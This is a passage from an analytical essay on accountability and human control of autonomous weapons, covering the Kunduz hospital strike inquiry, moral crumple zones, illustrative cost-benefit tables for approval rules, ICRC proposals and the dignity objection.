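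It also led to sanctions and reforms, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). The investigation identified 16 people for possible punishment, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands, formal counselling and retraining. More than 9,000 personnel received extra training on the rules for using force. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

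Nobody faced criminal charges or a court martial, according to the Associated Press' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016). Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not conclude that they had committed a war crime. Central Command said that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Doctors Without Borders replied that a grave breach need not be intentional and called the punishments out of proportion to the harm. No court decided whether the failures amounted to recklessness.

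The process was not independent either. Campbell appointed the investigators, although he brought the leading ones in from outside Afghanistan. He approved their main findings about the strike, replaced their recommendations and decided most of the sanctions himself. The published report withholds the names of those involved. Doctors Without Borders asked for an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission but received no answer. It also said victims could not take legal action against the American military.

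Kunduz therefore suggests that keeping people in charge does not ensure justice. Many people could be blamed, but none stood trial, because investigators found that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. This gap between carelessness and crime already exists, but autonomous weapons could widen it by making more wrongful deaths the result of malfunctions that nobody intended. At Kunduz, the people involved could at least explain what they had believed and why. If a weapon had chosen the hospital because it matched a stored shape, investigators would have depended much more on the weapon's records.

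### Should an army name one commander in advance?

The HALO Act would require naming an accountable commander before an attack, which would give investigators a starting point and might make that commander more careful. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* goes further and proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, even without any other link to their actions.

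Such a promise could reasonably commit a general to explain a strike, apologise and resign, but it should not be enough to send the general to prison. Criminal punishment is supposed to depend on what people did and knew, and agreeing to take the blame changes neither. A junior officer may also have little real choice about signing one.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it, to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much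 water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters and designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

Something similar could happen to the crew of an air-defence battery whose army has trained them to trust the battery's software. A named commander could also become a crumple zone, despite the higher rank. If a general is accountable for thousands of drones, punishing him or her after one bad strike may satisfy the public while the manufacturer keeps selling the same faulty target profile. But not everyone near a machine is a scapegoat. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the Kunduz crew had 68 minutes to ask headquarters whether the compound was on the protected list.

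### What would make accountability fair?

A commander who has to answer for a weapon needs the authority to refuse to use it. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a scenario in 2026 in which an ally's AI recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser to give an opinion. The commander did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. According to the article, officers can say no. That right means little if refusing harms an officer's career, or if headquarters treats every refusal as a delay the officer must explain. An army could check whether this happens by counting refusals and reviewing what happened to the officers who made them.

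Commanders must also understand the weapon well enough to know when to refuse to use it. They need its error rates in conditions like those they face, a list of things it cannot detect, and notice when new software changes either, but they do not need to read its code. The Cove suggests that the operator state the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data aloud, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. This would help to show what the commander had heard, but not that the commander understood it, because someone can acknowledge a confidence score without knowing that it is not an error rate.

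Finally, investigators need usable records. At Kunduz, they could compare the ground commander's account with the radio transcript and the aircraft's video and tracking data, which did not support his claim to have located the Afghan convoy when he authorised the strike. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent records would include the software version, the limits people had set, the sensor data behind the match, and what the commander's screen showed or left out. Sealing the records would make later tampering detectable, but someone outside the commander's unit must be able to open them. Records can also protect officers by showing that they asked for a test result and never received it.

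If a commander lacked any of these things, investigators should ask who was responsible for providing them. An official who hid a weapon's error rate is more to blame than the lieutenant who trusted the weapon. A headquarters is also more to blame than its subordinates if it kept the power to approve strikes but left them to bear the risk. After Kunduz, Campbell adopted a recommendation that each headquarters should instead assume the risk that comes with its own authority to approve.

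## When is a human control requirement proportionate to the risk?

Campbell wanted each headquarters to assume the risk that came with its power to approve strikes. A government that makes approval compulsory creates a risk too, because people may die while a weapon waits for an answer. Courts in many countries face a similar problem with laws that restrict people's rights, and their method suggests three questions about a control rule:

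1. Does the rule reduce harm? An approval rule fails at this point if reviewers accept every target they see.
2. Would a less burdensome rule do as well? If keeping a weapon out of towns prevents the same mistakes, nobody needs to approve each strike.
3. Does the harm that the rule prevents justify the burden that remains?

The burden of a human control requirement includes the lawful attacks an army has to give up, as well as the cost of extra staff and radio links. Devitt finds it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them so heavily that they lose the benefits of autonomy. Governments should judge a control rule that removes every advantage of a weapon as a ban, because it is one in effect.

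### A city and a ship

Suppose an army uses autonomous weapons against vehicles in a city, and a navy uses them to defend ships against missiles. Each force is considering a rule requiring a person to approve every engagement. The inputs below are invented. "Wrongful" attacks are those that hit something the force should not have attacked.

| Per 1,000 engagements | City | Ship defence |
|---|---|---|
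| Wrongful attacks without approval | 50 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Share of wrongful attacks that approval stops | 60% | 20% |
| Share of lawful attacks that approval loses | 10% | 50% |
| **Wrongful attacks prevented** | 30 | 0.2 |
| **Lawful attacks lost** | 95 | About 500 |
| **Lawful attacks lost for each wrongful one prevented** | 3.2 | About 2,500 |

The last row is the number of lawful attacks lost for each wrongful attack that approval stops. It equals *c*(1 − *w*) ÷ *sw*, where *w* is the share of attacks that are wrongful, *s* is the share of wrongful attacks that approval stops, and *c* is the share of lawful attacks lost because of approval. Approval is worth having if preventing one wrongful attack matters more than losing that many lawful ones.

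Whether requiring approval does more good than harm depends on what each attack would have done. Suppose a wrongful attack in the city kills four civilians on average, so approval saves 120 civilians by preventing 30 such attacks, but 95 lawful attacks are also lost. If each lost lawful attack leaves the enemy free to kill one person, 95 people die, and the rule still saves more lives than are lost. If the enemy kills two people each time, 190 die, and the rule does more harm than good.

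For the ship, suppose a wrongful attack kills 290 people, as the Vincennes's did. Preventing 0.2 such attacks would save 58 lives on average. The rule saves lives overall only if each missile the crew fail to intercept kills, on average, fewer than about 0.12 people. That is unlikely on a destroyer whose crew may have eleven seconds to decide, but it could be true of an uncrewed vessel. The Pentagon nevertheless exempts supervised defences of both kinds of vessel from senior review.

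The result for the city also depends on the other inputs. If the army can find half of the lost targets again, the number of lawful attacks that approval loses for each wrongful one it prevents falls from 3.2 to 1.6. If tired reviewers stop only 20% of wrongful attacks, this ratio rises to 9.5. It also rises as the weapon improves, reaching 16.5 if 1% of attacks are wrongful instead of 5%.

The law may forbid an army to make this trade. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon to attack troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. On that reading, an army that expects one strike in 20 to hit civilians could not lawfully send the weapon into the city without approval, however much it would gain. Even with approval, using the weapon might be unlawful, because 20 wrongful attacks would remain.

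### Would a lighter rule do as well?

Instead of requiring approval, a government could ban the weapon, let it attack while a supervisor holds a veto, confine it with prior limits, or rely on a review before anyone uses it. To compare these rules in the city, suppose, again with invented figures, that supervision stops 20% of wrongful attacks and 2% of lawful ones, and that prior limits stop 40% of wrongful attacks and 5% of lawful ones.

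| Rule in the city | Wrongful attacks prevented | Lawful attacks lost | Extra lawful attacks lost for each extra wrongful one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before deployment alone | 0 | 0 | – |
| Supervision with a veto | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Prior limits | 20 | 47.5 | 2.9 |
| Approval of each target | 30 | 95 | 4.8 |
| Ban | 50 | 950 | 43 |

Review scores zero because the weapon in the example has already passed one. The last column compares each rule with the one above it. The earlier figure for approval, 3.2 lawful attacks given up for each wrongful one prevented, was in comparison with having no rule. Compared with prior limits, the figure is 4.8. A government willing to give up four lawful attacks to prevent one wrongful attack should therefore choose prior limits, one willing to give up ten should require approval, and one willing to give up fifty should ban the weapon.

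The ban would lose as many attacks as the table shows only if no other weapon could carry them out. If piloted drones could carry out nine-tenths of them, a ban would lose only 95, as many as approval does. But the piloted drones would also make mistakes, so the ban would prevent fewer than 50 wrongful attacks.

Relying on national weapons reviews alone is the lightest option. Switzerland proposed an approach in Geneva based on strict reviews, which won wide support among military powers, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. Reviewers can reject a weapon that could not be used lawfully anywhere, but they cannot know who will be in a particular street next year. The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient, partly because governments disagree about which limits existing law imposes. Still, without the test results that reviewers examine, nobody could set sensible limits or know how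 often approval would be needed.

### Should autonomous weapons attack people?

The ICRC proposed two additions to the Geneva text in August 2026. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

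The ban on targeting people rests largely on how fast a person's legal status can change. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. A white flag means surrender in some countries but only a request to talk in others. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while doing so. The ICRC also warns that a swarm unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could keep striking them until nobody survived, which may violate the prohibition on denying quarter.

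This ban would be less burdensome than it sounds, because armies could still attack soldiers with weapons that a person aims, and arguably with weapons that find a target and wait for approval, which fall outside the ICRC's definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept human approval for a weapon such as the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun that guards the border with North Korea, where there are no civilians. The person who approves the shot can check whether the target is wounded or surrendering. The ban would mainly burden an army when jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon, or when the army has too few operators.

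Governments have protected people more strictly than equipment before. They restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. A year later, many agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, while mines designed for vehicles stayed legal. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and armies went on developing lasers to damage equipment. The ICRC infers that a ban works best before the weapon is in use. If a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim about the quadcopters near Bakhmut is true, it may already be too late for that. Recent withdrawals from the mine treaty also show that governments may abandon such a ban when they feel threatened.

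Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would prevent a different mistake. A weapon that recognises a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility lorries used by soldiers could easily hit the same model carrying refugees. The restriction would hardly limit an army fighting tanks and radars, but an army fighting an armed group that travels in pickup trucks would have to involve a person in almost every attack. That is reasonable in a town, where the group's trucks are hard to tell from civilian ones, but harder to justify on a desert road that only a military convoy uses.

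The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. Restricting the type of target as well would add protection mainly when armies fail to keep to that limit. Commanders can be wrong about whether an area is free of civilians, and a weapon that ignores ordinary lorries is then less likely to kill any who are there.

### Different rules for different weapons

The wrongful attacks in the city would probably cluster in certain places. For example, 200 of the 1,000 engagements might take place near homes and account for 40 of the 50 wrongful attacks.

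| Where approval is required | Wrongful attacks prevented | Lawful attacks lost | Lost for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 30 | 95 | 3.2 |
| Only near homes | 24 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Only away from homes | 6 | 79 | 13 |

A rule that required approval only near homes would keep four-fifths of the benefit with about a sixth of the downside. This is the basic argument for differentiated rules, and it depends on someone being able to predict where the mistakes will happen.

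Existing definitions of autonomous weapons are a poor basis for rules on human control. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the usual definition covers missile interceptors, landmines and, read literally, combat dogs. The GGE's description is limited to weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", but Lundgren and Wood point out that debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. They propose a basic definition to which lawyers and officials can add details such as the weapon's role and targets. A single rule for everything in the basic category would probably be too strict for a ship's guns or too weak for a drone over a city.

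The American objection to a single standard of human control is a good argument for setting several standards. A defence against drones, for example, may need less human involvement than a drone searching a crowded city, according to a Lieber Institute article. The article suggests minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter tiers of control for high-risk functions.

Governments would also have to decide which rules apply to a weapon that nobody foresaw. Under the ICRC's plan, an army could use it within the general limits unless it targeted people or was unpredictable. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that, by default, a person would have to choose its targets. Their default is safer if armies tend to underestimate new risks, but a single government might then block an exception for a harmless new defence.

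The level of control required could also rise with the risk to civilians. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores control from 0 to 1 on criteria that include understanding, prediction and the ability to override the system. The required score rises from 0.875 when there is an 85% chance that the target is civilian to 0.98 when the target is certain to be civilian. The paper found no published weights for its criteria, so these numbers are less exact than they look. More control also does not make an attack on a civilian object lawful, as the paper acknowledges.

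### Could autonomy protect civilians?

So far, the only drawback of requiring approval has been the loss of lawful attacks, but the United States argues that autonomy can also prevent harm to civilians. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Geneva talks, lists five ways it could do this: weapons that disarm themselves, software that spots civilians in video, better estimates of a strike's effects, more accurate targeting, and less need for troops to return fire at once. One of its examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

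The bridge is good evidence for precise weapons, but people had chosen it as the target, and software that searches video for civilians supports a human decision. A rule requiring human approval would allow both. The CBU-105 bomb and a land-based version of Phalanx are more relevant examples. The CBU-105 releases submunitions that search for armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided, and the land-based Phalanx shoots down rockets and mortar shells, which gives commanders time to consider their response. The paper does not measure how often any of these weapons hits the wrong target with and without human approval.

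Its point about returning fire is stronger. Soldiers under attack may shoot back before they can check who is nearby, whereas a robot with nobody on board can wait. But if the robot can wait, it can also wait for human approval, so a control requirement is less of a burden.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and engineers can program them to hold fire more readily. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who describe his argument, note that he also saw "daunting problems" in building such machines. They add that a machine with a better average record could still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

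Under an approval rule, a person checks the machine's choices, so governments need to compare that combination with the machine alone, rather than just asking whether machines or people make fewer mistakes. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve the results by catching its strangest errors, provided the reviewer does not reject too many legitimate targets.

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague studied how AI could help with such checks. Drawing on several thousand real incidents, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, propose software that would warn people when:

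- someone enters the area around a target;
- the scene has changed since analysts estimated the civilian harm;
- the vehicle they are tracking is no longer the one they started with;
- a protective symbol such as a red cross is visible.

The four tools are mostly proposals, although Australian forces had tested symbol recognition in the field. Lewis and Ilachinski also point out that a precise weapon does not protect civilians whom an army has mistaken for its target. Each tool warns a person, who must still have the time and power to act. The study therefore supports using more AI in targeting, but not removing human approval.

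### Is it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill?

Suppose engineers cut the city weapon's error rate from 5% to 0.1%. In every 1,000 attacks, human approval would then prevent 0.6 wrongful ones and about 100 lawful ones, so reducing errors would be a weak reason to require it. Many people would still object to letting the weapon attack without approval. ICRC (2026) lists "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" as an ethical problem separate from harm to civilians and breaches of the law. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, also distinguishes machine error from the perceived impropriety of letting machines decide whether to kill.

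Sparrow, who also wrote about the responsibility gap, bases this objection on human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that he develops the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that people owe each other recognition as persons even in war. A soldier who decides to shoot an enemy has some relationship with that person, even if it is hostile. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon selects the enemy, nobody decides whether that person should live or die, and that this is deeply disrespectful even if the target is lawful.

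The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a lion hunting its prey is not being selfish or inconsiderate, and that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces killing to checking that a target is legitimate. A person can also consider the value of a life, and may spare someone the law would allow them to kill. Burri's comparison also leaves out the people who send the weapon, and any disrespect would come from them. People might well blame someone who released a lion into a village, even though nobody blames a lion for a lack of respect.

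Those people do make a decision, but about a type of target rather than an individual. Artillery crews often do the same when they fire at a position without knowing who is there. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of ordinary warfare violates it. Sparrow's supporters could accept that conclusion, or reply that an artillery crew at least chooses the place and the moment. But human approval does not guarantee respect. An officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds, mainly because the target is male, has given that person very little consideration.

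The dignity objection is harder to defend if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than one that needs human approval. Anyone who treats the objection as absolute must accept the extra deaths, even though those civilians have dignity too. It is easier to defend dignity as one consideration among several, but its supporters then have to say how many extra deaths they would accept to protect it.

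The dignity argument also has a limited scope, since it gives no reason to require human approval before a ship's guns shoot down a missile or an uncrewed drone. But it does apply to a tank with soldiers inside, which the ICRC's proposals would let an autonomous weapon attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more consistent, because they would require at least human approval for attacks on people and on vehicles or places with people inside.

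Some governments use the Martens Clause to give moral objections legal weight. This passage in the laws of war protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no specific rule covers a case. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that compliance with the clause was one of governments' major concerns about fully autonomous weapons. The clause makes public opinion relevant but does not specify how strongly people must object or how to weigh their objection against lives.

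### Who pays, and who should decide?

The people an approval rule protects are rarely the people it endangers. In the city, the rule makes residents safer, but the lost attacks leave the attacking army's soldiers, and perhaps civilians in a town under rocket fire, in more danger. At sea, it protects airline passengers at greater risk to sailors. Removing the rule would shift the risk back to the residents and passengers.

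Governments answer to their own voters, so they have a reason to give their own soldiers' deaths more weight than foreign civilians'. In the first version of the city example, requiring approval saved 120 civilians but led to 95 more deaths on the attacking side. A defence ministry that gave a foreign civilian's death a fifth of the weight of a death on its own side would count the 120 as 24 and reject the rule, while the city's residents would support it.

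Commanders know most about a particular battle, but delay also harms them most directly. It makes sense for them to tighten a general rule when conditions are worse than its drafters expected, but not to decide alone when to drop it. Leaving the matter to each government, as the United States prefers, has a similar weakness. In March 2026 its delegation proposed the standard of "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. Good faith matters, but a ministry could have it and still undervalue foreign lives.

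International negotiation gives a voice to the countries where these weapons might be used. But the CCW's consensus rule favours governments that want to use the weapons over those that fear them, because there can be no new restriction without agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" in the November conference's final report. Willing states could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on landmines, but the main military powers might not join.

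It would help to separate the facts from the value judgement. Independent testers could measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, how many of those attacks human reviewers stop, and how many lawful attacks the review also prevents. Legislators and treaty negotiators could then argue openly about how many lawful attacks they would give up to prevent a wrongful one. Armed forces hold most of the data, so it seems fair to make them justify any exception. A navy could probably justify one for guns that fire only at incoming missiles. An army that wanted to drop human approval for attacks in a city would have to disclose error rates it might prefer to keep secret, and if it refused, the requirement would stay.
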